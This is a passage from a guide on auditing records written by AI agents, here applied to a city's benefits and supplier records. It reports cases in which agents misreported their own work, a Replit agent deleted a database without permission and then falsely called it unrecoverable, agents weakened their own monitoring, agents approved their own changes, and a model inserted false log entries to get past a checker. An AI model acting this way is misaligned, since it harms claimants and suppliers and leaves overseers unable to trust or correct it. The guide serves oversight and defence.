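2. The permanent log receives a hash of the words and the key, along with the entry number, the time and a random reference in place of the claimant's name.
3. To check the note later, an auditor hashes the words and the key again and compares the result with the log.
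4. To erase the note, the office deletes the words and the key, including any backup copies. The hash stays where it is, so the chain or tree remains intact.

The key prevents anyone from working out an entry by guessing its value and checking the guess against the hash. An interview note has only a few possible values, so without a key anyone could hash "attended" and "missed" and see which one matches. A monthly benefit in whole dollars between $0 and $2,000 would take at most 2,001 guesses. If each entry has its own long random key, guessing won't work once the office has destroyed that key.

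The EDPB still counts the hash as personal data, so the office has to protect it and justify keeping it. The board also accepts encrypting the data in the permanent record and destroying the decryption key when the data is due for deletion. But it warns that even the best encryption will eventually become breakable if the record lasts indefinitely. Keeping the words in a separate database is safer, because deleting them leaves no encrypted copy to break.

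Someone could also use erasure as a pretext for removing evidence. The office should therefore treat erasure as a sensitive write that no agent can make alone. It should log who approved the erasure, when and under which rule, without repeating the deleted words. Before approving it, the officer should check whether the entry is part of an open complaint or investigation.

Whole entries also reach the end of their legal retention period. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to delete these and prove that nothing else was deleted. In the city's log, each entry would carry a "keep until" date, and each hash higher up the tree would also cover the latest such date beneath it. If the latest date under hash 1–4 has passed, the operator can delete all four entries and keep only that hash and its date. An auditor can then see from the date that none of the four still had to be kept. The office has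 to finish any audit of those entries before the operator deletes them, because afterwards the operator can no longer prove what they contained.

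## Checking agent-written records against an independent source

Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, stole $53.7 million over two decades from a city of about 16,000 people. According to a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois, *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, she opened a bank account in the city's name in December 1990 that she alone controlled. She moved money between the city's real accounts and then into the secret one, and wrote 159 fake State of Illinois invoices to show auditors a reason for the payments.

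On 8 September 2009, for example, she moved $350,000 from two city accounts into Dixon's Capital Development Fund. The same day she wrote a $350,000 check from the fund, payable to "Treasurer", and deposited it in the secret account. She justified the payment with a false invoice for a sewer project and spent $225,000 of the money on a horse called Pizzazzy Lady.

An auditor comparing that payment with its invoice would have found that they matched, because Crundwell had produced both. The fund's bank statement would have matched too, since the $350,000 had left the fund. The state's own list of what it had billed to Dixon could have exposed the theft, and so could the statements for the secret account. Crundwell kept those statements from her colleagues by collecting the city's mail herself. When she was away, she had a relative or another employee put her mail aside.

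In 2011 Crundwell took 16 weeks of leave. The employee standing in for her asked for all of the city's bank statements and took those for the secret account to the mayor, who had not known the account existed. The appeals court that upheld her sentence, however, wrote in *United States of America v. Rita A. Crundwell* (reproduced on FindLaw) that a statement reached the mayor by accident. Either way, he saw a record from the bank that Crundwell had failed to intercept. The bank and the auditors had missed the fraud for more than 20 years, although the court thought the auditors' routine spot checks of invoices should have found it much earlier.

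The stand-in's request revealed the secret account because it covered every account. Reconciling only the accounts the city knew about, however carefully, would have missed it.

A harness that writes both the log and the documents behind it is in much the same position as Crundwell. Hash chains and outside checkpoints would show that nobody had altered the log after it was written, but not that its entries were true, and her 159 fake invoices would have passed the same checks.

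### Comparing two records in both directions

Suppose the harness's log for the month holds 10,000 writes. The city also has a database gateway, a program that every write must pass through on its way to the records, and the gateway counted 10,003 completed writes. It is tempting to look for three missing entries. But the totals show only that

entries missing from the log − entries invented in the log = 3

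If an agent's records contain three fewer entries than the independent source, five entries could be missing and two invented, or 503 missing and 500 invented. An entry with the right identifier but the wrong amount doesn't change the count.

The comparison therefore has to run in both directions. Going from the gateway's record to the log tests completeness, meaning whether the log holds everything that happened. Going from the log to the gateway's record tests occurrence, meaning whether everything in the log happened. International auditing standards treat these as separate questions, as Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out. In the city office, the procedure would be as follows:

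1. Get each record directly from the system that wrote it, for the same period. A write just before midnight may carry different dates in the two records, so include a few minutes on either side.
2. Match the entries by identifier. Each entry may match only one entry in the other record.
3. Compare the content of each matched pair, including the old value, the new value and the account that made the change.
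4. List the entries that appear only in the gateway's record, those that appear only in the log, and the matched pairs that differ.
5. Explain each difference, with evidence from somewhere other than the two records.
6. Have somebody who writes neither record decide whether to accept each explanation. An agent may suggest explanations but may not clear a difference.

The result might look like this:

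| Difference | Number | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the gateway's record | 5 | Three writes happened while the log was restarting. An IT administrator made one with the invoice agent's login. Nobody can explain the fifth, a change to a supplier's phone number. |
| Only in the log | 2 | The database rejected both writes, but the harness logged them as successful. |
| In both, with different content | 1 | The log shows an invoice for $1,480 and the gateway shows $14,800. |

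The phone number is the most worrying of these, because the purchasing officer relies on it to confirm changes to a supplier's bank account. The office should hold payments to that supplier until it has an explanation. It should not add an ordinary entry to the log to make the totals agree, since that would hide the gap from the next auditor. Innocent differences can also do harm, because if one of the rejected writes was meant to restore a benefit, the claimant is still without the money.

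Comparing content requires a log that includes the content. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes covering an action from recording enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that shows an agent called the database, but not what it requested, covers the action but can't be used for step 3.

The comparison should also include fields that the agent had no reason to touch. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, a 2026 study of damage by agents, the success check for one task covered only the two fields that mattered for the goal. Agents damaged the data in 58 runs of that task, and the check passed 21 of them. In all 21, the agent had left the change's status field untouched but damaged something else.

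### Why an agent's own check is not enough

An agent can read a record back after changing it and quote the new value, which looks like outside evidence. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, describes an agent that had to turn off a user's automatic email reply. The agent sent the text "False" instead of the logical value false. The software treats any non-empty text as true, so the automatic reply stayed on. The agent reported success and quoted the returned value and the time of the update.

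Agents often read records back already. In the experiments in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), agents wrongly reported 21 tasks as complete, and in 20 of those cases the agent had read something back first. An outside check can also miss errors if it runs too early. In another set of trials, 16 outcomes broke the agreed terms. The agents accepted 12 of them, and a direct check of the system's state at the time of the agent's report still passed nine. The city should therefore compare records after changes have had time to take effect, for example the next morning.

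Sometimes an agent leaves no report to check. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested small open models on database tasks that contained hazards. When an agent did damage, it failed to give a usable account at least a fifth of the time, usually because it ran out of turns before it could report. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the change. Larger models may report more reliably, but even an honest agent can't report anything if it stops halfway.

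Totals need the same checks as single entries. *FinBalance* (2026), an accounting benchmark, scores both the balance sheet a model reports and the one that fixed software recalculates from the model's journal entries. The two can differ because a model may get every entry right and then add them up wrongly. An office can avoid relying on the agent's arithmetic by having ordinary software produce the totals.

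### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that a log written by the party under audit can never confirm that every action followed the rules. Suppose an agent sends two emails, both with valid approval, and logs both. If it had also sent a third email without approval and left it out of the log, the log would be identical.

An auditor who reads only this log has to reach the same verdict in both histories. Confirming that every email had approval would be wrong in the second history, and denying it would be wrong in the first. A sound rule, which never confirms a false claim or rejects a true one, can therefore only return "undecidable". This is true however detailed the log is and however carefully the auditor reads it.

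In Zhao's invented example, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm claims that a person approves every external email. Before anyone can check this, the firm has to name the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the question and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim then narrows to say that for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, a signed-in person had already approved a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash.

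Three systems hold the evidence. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records each delivery and computes the attachment's hash itself.

| What the auditor has | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable for March | Settings show what the agent could do, not what it sent |
| Email 19: the agent's log, the grant and the delivery all agree | This email complied | Three separate systems recorded the same recipient and hash |
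| Email 23: the user pressed "confirm" in the chat window, but the server holds no grant | The March claim is false | The confirmation is not a grant |
| Email 31: the agent's log names no grant, and the server lost that hour's records | Undecidable for this email | A grant may have existed |
| The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth | A person may have used the same account |

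The verdict on email 23 holds only if the server's list of grants is complete for the relevant time. The list was incomplete for email 31, so calling that email a violation would treat a lost record as proof that no approval existed, though losing the record is itself a serious failing.

Zhao derives three conditions for confirming a claim of this kind. The first is that an independent record must cover the actions the claim is about. If the agent could have sent one more unapproved email without changing any record outside its control, the auditor can't confirm the claim, because the evidence would be the same whether or not the agent sent that email.

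Approval must also apply to the exact action, and the record of it must come from a source other than the agent. If only the agent's log shows that a person approved the recipient and attachment, no one may have approved them. The city's approval grants meet this condition if the approval service keeps its own list of them.

Finally, a log's completeness needs a separate test from its integrity. If an agent sends four emails but logs only three, signing those three entries does not reveal the missing one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, is designed so that nobody can alter recorded events undetected, but it explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

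The conditions make a claim much easier to disprove than to confirm. To disprove the March claim, a reviewer needs only one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete list of grants that doesn't cover it. To confirm the claim, the reviewer has to match every email delivered that month to a grant.

The proofs assume that independent systems record accurately and that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. The second assumption is generous, since a harness can log writes that never happened. Dropping it would not make the log more conclusive, because even more histories would then fit the same entries. But it would weaken the case for disproof, since an entry in the agent's log would no longer prove that the agent sent the email. Zhao's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Zhao has not tested the method on a real organisation's claims.

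### Logs that were false when written

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. None had one, though three kept an append-only log written by that same software. Models read the code and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from a second company also found no framework that qualified. The survey left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

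The researchers then gave one coding harness, Aider, a hash chain over its own record and made it write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs, Aider left out the model's reply. In the other 14, it added a statement that every test had passed, which the model had not written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever Aider had written.

Another harness, SWE-agent, produced incomplete records even when nobody interfered with them. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It also rejected calls that contained a setting it didn't accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the saved records. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

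Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could notice that something is wrong with a record by reading it closely. They removed, rewrote or added a single item in each of 115 records, then gave the altered and original versions to separate readers.

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Clean records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
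| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Claude was best at telling altered entries from unaltered ones, but it still missed about half of the alterations. Gemini caught more, mainly because it flagged far more entries overall. If 100 of the city's 10,000 monthly entries were false and the same rates applied, Claude would catch 49 of them and wrongly flag 495 others, while Gemini would catch 85 and wrongly flag about 4,160. The researchers had screened the changes to make them hard to spot, so clumsier tampering would probably be caught more often.

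Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of the 13 faithful ones. When asked the same question, it flagged all 14 invented sentences. When asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

The records were still useful for diagnosis, and the three models correctly named the fault the agent was fixing in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overstated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An office that asks a model to review its logs should therefore check which system wrote the supporting document, rather than accept the model's assurance that an entry has independent support.

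### What a second writer caught

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger at two points a harness cannot avoid. One part recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, and the other recorded the programs that ran and the files that changed. Simple software then compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions, without relying on a model's judgment.

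In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the matching rules before making 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. They altered copies of 66 of the resulting records.

| Type of alteration | Caught |
|---|---|
| Something added | 19 of 19 |
| Something rewritten | 16 of 17 |
| Something removed | 29 of 30 |
| All | 64 of 66 |

The software flagged none of the 84 clean records for invented or rewritten content. It correctly reported omissions in 15 of them, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. Loose rules would also produce few false alarms, so the researchers tested for this by comparing clean records with the ledger from a different task. None of the 199 records they tried matched.

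The rewrite that went undetected changed a test's output from "failed" to "passed" in the last message of a run. The harness never sent that message back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic had no copy to compare it with.

In an earlier test on 115 records, the method caught 109 alterations. With only the exceptions that the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals. Most of these false alarms were final outputs like the one above, and adding exceptions for them reduced the number of false alarms to one.

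An office will also need exceptions, such as for writes that the database retried, and each one could let a false entry through. In a later test with another harness, Cline, the software detected a false test result but then ignored it under an exception for shortened outputs. Somebody who writes neither record should approve each exception. Exceptions should depend on the type of entry, not its wording, because a dishonest party can copy wording.

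The researchers also gave a model the matching rules, the exceptions and the ledger, and asked it to slip one false item into each of 100 records. The software rejected all 65 items with newly written text but passed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because it checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. A stricter version, which in most cases let each ledger item support only one item in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. The equivalent in the city's books would be using one bank payment of $18,400 to support two entries for Harbour Paving, which is why step 2 of the procedure allows each entry only one match.

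In the hardest case, the model also received false results. The harness changed a failed test into a pass before the result reached either the model or the record, so the ledger of model traffic showed a pass. The operating system's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, exposed the falsification in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no alarm in the 14 runs without it. A second writer that sees only the agent's conversation can therefore record the same false information the agent receives, so the office also needs a second writer at the point where a change to its records takes effect.

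These were coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, and the researchers ran the ledger themselves. The city's entries have fixed fields, which should make them easier to match than free text, but nobody has measured that. Storage and delay are unlikely to be obstacles, since the necessary records took up about as much space as the harness's own, and passing model calls through the logging program typically added about a thousandth of a second.

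### Where to put second writers

Agents can only change institutional records through a few systems, and several of these already keep their own records. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents, places its observers at points an agent must pass through to act, such as model calls and tool calls, and numbers the entries at each point. *Notarized Agents* (2026) has the service that receives a request write the receipt, because the agent does not control that service.

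For the city office, four places are worth considering:

| Second writer | What it can confirm | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Each payment, the account it went to, and every account in the city's name | Whether the city owed the money |
| Database | Each change to a record, including changes that didn't come from an agent | Whether anybody approved the change |
| Mail gateway | The recipient, time and attachment of each email | Messages that left by another route |
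| Model provider | What the harness sent the model and what the model returned | Whether the tool results in those messages were true |

The office should check agent-written records first against the bank and the database, because they record what happened to the money and the files. Many databases can log every change. Kaya and colleagues note that this log is on by default in MySQL but off in MariaDB. The office should turn the log on and copy it continuously to a server that neither the agents nor the harness can write to.

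The model provider's copy is more useful for investigating an incident than for routine checks. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in their main test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. They fetched those copies within 24 hours. When they later tested two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. An office that plans to rely on such copies should first find out how long the provider keeps them and whether it keeps them all. The copies may contain claimants' personal details, so the office should keep only what it needs for the comparison.

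Case files are harder to check, since no bank statement can confirm an agent's note that a claimant missed an interview. The front desk's sign-in sheet and the phone system's call log can each be used to check part of the note. The claimant is another source. If a mailing service that the agents can't instruct sends a letter after every change that could affect a benefit, the claimant has a chance to object before the payment stops. Some claimants won't open the letter or won't feel able to argue, so an unanswered letter doesn't confirm the note.

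### How a second writer fails

Two records are not independent if one person can change both. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a 2026 design for audit evidence, points out that if the organisation under audit runs an append-only log, the auditor still has to trust the organisation. The first version of Dai and colleagues' ledger had the same weakness because the harness and the outside observer shared a database login. The harness could have added entries in the observer's name, although it did not. For the main test, the researchers gave each a separate login that allowed it to write only its own entries.

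Administrators can also switch a second writer off. Kaya and colleagues loaded their test data into MySQL with the change log off. That was reasonable for an experiment, but in an office the same setting could be used to hide a change. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI has found its own agents weakening the systems that monitored them. Neither agents nor the people who instruct them should have rights over the second writer. A different administrator should run it, and the office should get an alert whenever the second writer's records stop arriving.

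The record must also reach the reviewer without passing through the people or agents it is used to check. If the payment agent downloads the bank statement and saves it in the reconciliation folder, the agent controls what the reviewer sees, as Crundwell did by collecting the mail. The reviewer should download the statement with a separate login.

A gateway records only what passes through it. If an agent finds an old database password in a settings file and connects directly, the gateway's record and the agent's log may match even though both lack the change. Dai and colleagues prevented this by running each harness on a closed network whose only exit was the logging program, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The city can do the same by making the database accept connections only from the gateway. It should also compare the gateway's record with the database's own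 change log, which would include a direct write.

Crundwell's secret account was a bypass of this kind, and the remedy is to check the list of sources as well as their contents. Once a year, the office could ask its bank to list every account under the city's name and tax number, and query the database for every login with write access. The bank's list would omit accounts at other banks, so a reviewer should also look for large payments to accounts that nobody recognises.

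A request for all the records may return only some of them. *Notarized Agents* gives the example of a log operator who returns ten receipts when twenty exist, and each of the ten passes every cryptographic test. The owner can download the whole log and search it without the operator's help, or have services send each receipt to several independent logs so that one dishonest operator can't hide it. For a bank account, the opening and closing balances can reveal missing payments, because the payments in between have to account for the difference.

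The outside source can also be wrong. In the Harbour Paving fraud, the ledger and the bank's record matched because the false information had arrived earlier in an email. A supplier that sends false bills can also send a monthly statement that agrees with them. In that case a third record from the same supplier adds nothing, so the reviewer should ask the department that ordered the work whether it was done.

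## Testing the controls and handling failures

A control can fail because its rule is wrong or because people don't follow it. Auditors therefore test a control's design and its operation separately. Suppose the city told its purchasing officer to confirm a new bank account by phoning the number in the email that announced it. That design is bad because the officer could make every call and still approve a fraudster's account. If the rule says to call the number already on file, but the officer skips the call on busy Fridays, the design is sound but the operation has failed.

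The PCAOB, the board that oversees the outside auditors of American public companies, sets the standard they follow when they examine a company's controls over its accounts. That standard, *AS 2201*, says a walkthrough is ordinarily enough to judge a control's design. In the city office, the auditor would follow one real change of bank account from the supplier's email to the first payment, and ask at each step what would happen if something were missing.

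Judging operation usually takes more cases and stronger evidence. The standard ranks four kinds, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | City example |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | The officer says that every supplier gets a call |
| Observation | The auditor watches the officer make a call |
| Inspection | The auditor reads the approval grants and the notes of the calls |
| Re-performance | The auditor phones the supplier and compares the account number with the file |

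Inquiry alone is never sufficient. An agent's statement that it checked an entry is only inquiry, however detailed it is.

The PCAOB generally treats an automated control as lower risk than one that depends on a person, provided the controls over the computer system work. That assumption is reasonable for fixed software but poor for a model that checks entries, since Jing's models often gave different answers to the same case. The office should test such a checker as it would test a clerk, repeat the test whenever somebody changes the model, the prompt or the tools, and record which versions each result applies to.

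The tester also has to be independent. Auditors may not rely on the work of people with little objectivity, even if those people are competent. An agent could run the scripts below, but someone outside the finance office should choose the cases, set the pass marks and read the results.

### A test plan for the city office

| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute approvals | Matches all 400 sensitive writes in a month, taken from the database's own change log, with the approval service's list of grants | A write with no grant, a late grant or a grant for a different change, or an approver who also instructed the agent |
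| Try an unapproved change | In a test copy, submits a change of bank account with no grant, then with a used, an expired and an altered one, then writes directly to the database with the agent's login | Any of the changes takes effect, or nobody receives an alert |
| Plant errors | Puts 50 wrong entries among a month's genuine ones | The checkers catch fewer than the target set beforehand, or a planted bank account reaches a payment run |
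| Remove a log entry | In a test copy, deletes one entry and recalculates every later fingerprint | No person reports it by the end of the next working day |
| Withhold evidence | Gives the checker only the first page of a long letter | The checker gives any answer except "could not check" |
| Interrupt a second writer | Stops the database's change log from reaching its outside server for an hour | Nobody asks why |

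The first test uses the method that Manji applied to code changes. A script can run it every night on every sensitive write, so it needs no sampling. The script has to read the raw records, because a summary can be wrong in the same way as the control.

The second test needs one properly approved change among the bad ones, because if the test database is down, every attempt will fail and the control will seem to have passed. The tester should also confirm that the copy has the same settings as the live system, then repeat a harmless attempt there, such as changing an invented supplier's phone number without a grant.

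When a tester removes a log entry and recalculates the fingerprints, only a comparison with the outside auditor's checkpoints will reveal the change. This tests people as much as software, because the control fails if a program records the mismatch in a file that nobody opens.

Planted errors are false records, so they need some care. The tester should use invented suppliers and claimants, so that a missed error hurts nobody, and have fixed software hold any planted payment before it goes out. Before the test, the tester should give the outside auditor a hash of the list of planted errors. Otherwise an insider could later pass off a real fraud as part of the test. The errors should resemble ones the office has actually made, because obvious mistakes will make the checkers look better than they are.

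The results also give a rough estimate of the errors still in the records. Suppose the checkers catch 45 of the 50 planted errors, or 90%, and find 90 genuine errors in the same month. There were then probably about 100 genuine errors, and the checkers missed about 10. But catching 45 out of 50 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 78% to 97%, so they may have missed between about 3 and 25, or more if genuine errors are harder to spot than planted ones.

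The office should test its reviewers too. Zhao proposes planting known violations in a full set of records, then deleting fields, whole entries or the independent record, and re-signing the shortened log. The test would measure correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable", false accusations and the time each check took. Nobody has yet run this test on Zhao's method, but an office could try it with a dozen cases.

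Under the PCAOB's standard, a control can be effective without working every time. This is sensible for checks that depend on a person's or a model's reading, but fixed software that accepts one used grant will probably accept the next. The standard also bases the severity of a weakness on what could happen, whether or not it has happened, so an agent that can approve its own changes is a serious finding even if it has never done so.

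### How many tests are enough

Some tests take too long to run on every change, so the auditor will want to take a random sample. For example, the city makes 90 changes to suppliers' bank accounts a month, or 1,080 a year, and phoning the supplier again about every change would take 180 hours at ten minutes a call.

Suppose the control fails for a fraction *p* of changes. A randomly chosen change then passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent choices all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the auditor needs a sample so large that a clean result would be unlikely if the rate were really *p* or higher:

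(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For *p* = 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 tests without a failure. For *p* = 1%, it is 298.1, so the auditor needs 299.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | Hours at ten minutes each | Tests needed if the plan allows one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 5% of the time | 59 | 10 | 93 |
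| Fails less than 1% of the time | 299 | 50 | 473 |

The auditor has to choose the row and the number of failures allowed before testing starts. Adding tests after a failure until the average looks acceptable invalidates the stated confidence. Even when the auditor follows the plan, a clean sample of 59 is modest evidence, because it doesn't rule out a failure rate just under 5%, which would mean about 50 unconfirmed bank accounts a year.

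The arithmetic also depends on conditions that are easy to break, such as the tests being independent. Suppose a deputy covers for the purchasing officer on one day in 20 and never phones anyone. The control then fails 5% of the time, and the formula gives 59 clean tests a probability of only 4.8%. But if the auditor picks one day at random and takes all 59 tests from it, there is a 95% chance that they will all pass. Choosing changes at random from the whole year avoids this problem.

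Agents can fail together in a similar way. If 59 planted errors go to one checker whose memory inclines it to approve, the results may be little more informative than a single test. The tests should cover many separate instances of the checker, with the orchestrator running as usual, since it could influence all of them.

A random sample will probably miss a rare failure, such as a single fraud. The auditor would need to check 1,026 of the year's 1,080 changes to have a 95% chance of including the only fraudulent one. Sampling can measure how often a control fails, but an office that cannot tolerate a single failure needs a control that covers every change.

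The formula is also unreliable if people or agents behave differently during a test. Staff may make every phone call in the week the auditors visit. A model may check a test invoice more carefully because it has a suspiciously round amount and comes from a supplier with no history. Running 299 tests is then no better than running 59, because both measure behaviour under test. PCAOB tells auditors to vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year to make them hard to predict. Sampling old records also helps, because nobody knew when they were created which ones an auditor would pick.

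### Emergency override

Sooner or later the approval service will be down on the day that benefits are due. An office with no official way round the control will invent one, probably a shared password, so it should set up an emergency override in advance:

- Two senior people can open it together, each with their own security key. They should not be people who instruct the agents. In the city, they might be the city clerk and the finance director.
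- It permits one named type of write. It never gives access to the log, the second writers or the list of approvers.
- It closes by itself after an hour. Keeping it open longer takes both people again and a new written reason.
- Opening it immediately sends a notice to the outside auditor and a council member.
- On the next working day, somebody who took no part compares every write made under it with the original documents, and either approves the write or has it reversed.

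An override that nobody has reviewed by the deadline should count as a failed control. If the office uses overrides every month, the ordinary process needs more deputies or a more reliable server.

Agents must not control the override. An agent with a task to finish may treat any obstacle as an emergency, and an attacker who takes over the agent could bypass every approval. At Bashi AI, agents issued every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts. From 30 September, the agents suspended the rule under a recorded emergency, but no person had to decide on each suspension. An agent may report a problem and request the override, but a person must activate it.

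Stopping the agents' writes is much safer than bypassing the controls, so it should be easier. Any officer should be able to do it alone, without giving a reason first. Each halt needs a follow-up within the hour, because a stopped system can leave a claimant unpaid.

### Recovering from a false record

Suppose Harbour Paving phones to ask where its $18,400 is, three weeks after the supplier agent entered the fraudster's account number. The office should then work in this order:

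1. **Stop the writes.** Somebody switches off the executor for the supplier file and holds all payments to suppliers whose accounts changed recently. Benefits can continue unless there is reason to doubt them too. Somebody else asks the bank to try to recall the payment, which becomes less likely to succeed with every hour.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** The office copies the logs, the original email, the approval grants, and the agent's memory, prompt and version to a place that no agent can write to, and gives the outside auditor a hash of the copies. Records with a short life come first. Claude Code, for instance, deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, according to Manji.
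3. **Revoke the credentials.** This covers the agent's own login, any permissions it passed to other agents, and any password it could have read. The office then tries the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work.
4. **Rebuild from outside sources.** The office lists everything the same instance wrote and every later entry that relied on those writes. It confirms each bank account with the supplier, using a phone number from before the incident, and checks past payments against statements taken directly from the bank.
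5. **Correct by new entries.** The false account number stays in the history, with a correcting entry that points to it.
6. **Notify those affected.** These include Harbour, any other supplier or claimant whose record was wrong, the outside auditor, and anyone who received a copy of the false record.

The office should save evidence before revoking the agent's credentials because shutting down an agent can erase its working memory. Once writes have stopped, a delay of a few minutes should do little harm. But if an intruder is still reading claimants' files, the office should revoke the credentials at once and accept that it may lose some evidence. Notification can't always wait until the end, because a claimant whose benefit stopped by mistake needs the money and an explanation the same day.

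Loading a backup made before the false entry on a separate machine, comparing it with the current records and correcting only what was false is safer than restoring the whole database. In three weeks, the city's agents make about 7,000 writes, nearly all of them correct, and a full restoration would remove those along with the false entry.

Before the agents restart, the office should repeat the test that would have revealed the weakness. For Harbour, that means sending a false change-of-account request from an outside email address and confirming that it stops at the purchasing officer.

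A full restoration makes more sense after a deletion. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a company that runs a community for entrepreneurs, posted that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a database without permission. The agent itself called this "a catastrophic error in judgment". According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), Replit's spokesperson Patrick Purvis said that the company's checkpoints had made it possible to reverse the deletion. (Replit's checkpoints are saved states of a project, unlike the log fingerprints described earlier.)

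Purvis said that after the deletion the agent had "hallucinated" and told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible. Someone who believed it might have given up or started to rebuild the data by hand. Replit responded by making the agent search the company's documentation before answering. That should help, but an office should not need to ask an agent whether its records are recoverable. It should keep written recovery instructions and a backup that no agent can delete, and its staff should practise restoring the records.

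A practice run every few months would restore the latest backup to a spare machine and compare it with the database gateway's record. The run fails if an entry is missing, if it takes longer than the office can manage without its records, or if it needs a password that an agent holds.

Restoring data does not undo every effect of the original change. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells software for reversing agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside an organisation are harder to undo. Avinash Rajeev of PwC recommends leaving critical changes to an ordinary script, which can save the original value or the exact reverse operation as it runs. The city's executor could do this for every write, but restoring the saved value would only correct Harbour's account number and would not recover the $18,400.

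### What outside rules require

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s, requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting at least once a year, according to the study guide CPA Exams Mastery. The assessment covers both design and operation. In an audit under AS 2201, the outside auditor then forms a separate opinion. A material weakness is a flaw that could plausibly let a significant error into the accounts. If there is even one, the auditor cannot call the controls effective, although the accounts themselves may be correct.

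These rules leave large gaps for agents. They do not bind a city, and they concern financial statements, so a false note in a case file would seldom matter under them. The auditor does not have to search for lesser weaknesses, and an $18,400 fraud would usually be too small to count at a large company. Under the standard, the auditor checks whether the "person performing the control" has the authority and competence to do it, but the standard does not specify whether an agent could be that person. For companies with too few staff to divide duties, PCAOB tells the auditor to evaluate the alternative controls. An alternative control that catches only errors of a million dollars or more is inadequate if a smaller error would be material.

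SOC 2 is more flexible. Its change-management criterion, CC8.1, calls for a company to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way, but as Manji explains, it does not require two people. The company chooses what evidence to offer, so a customer reading a SOC 2 report should find out which control the auditor tested and whether edits to an agent's prompt counted as changes.

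Manji expects an auditor to test the changes that reached the live product and to treat approvals from the lead's account as Manji's own. Bashi AI plans to disclose in its system description that agents submitted those approvals. Manji also expects the auditor to treat an approval given after a recorded emergency differently from a missing approval. No auditor had yet examined the evidence, so these expectations are one engineer's predictions.

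The EU AI Act is the only one of these rules written for AI. The 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, delayed the Act's main requirements for "high-risk" systems. These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The longer deadline for existing systems in public authorities, described earlier, is still 2 August 2030.

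If the city were in the EU, a case agent that proposes stopping benefits would probably be classed as high-risk, but the agents that handle suppliers' invoices probably would not. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page counts a system as high-risk if it recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive a benefit. It exempts a system that transcribes and summarises an interview, provided the case handler is present and can check the summary. The law firm McCann FitzGerald described the Commission's guidelines on this classification as a draft open for comment, so the examples may change.

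Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and follow it after it goes on sale. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification. It does not specify who should write the log, whether an administrator can alter it, or whether anyone must compare it with a second record. A log written entirely by the harness could therefore satisfy the article's wording even if it were false.

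*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation and weak oversight. Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. Zhao reports that in September 2026 an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

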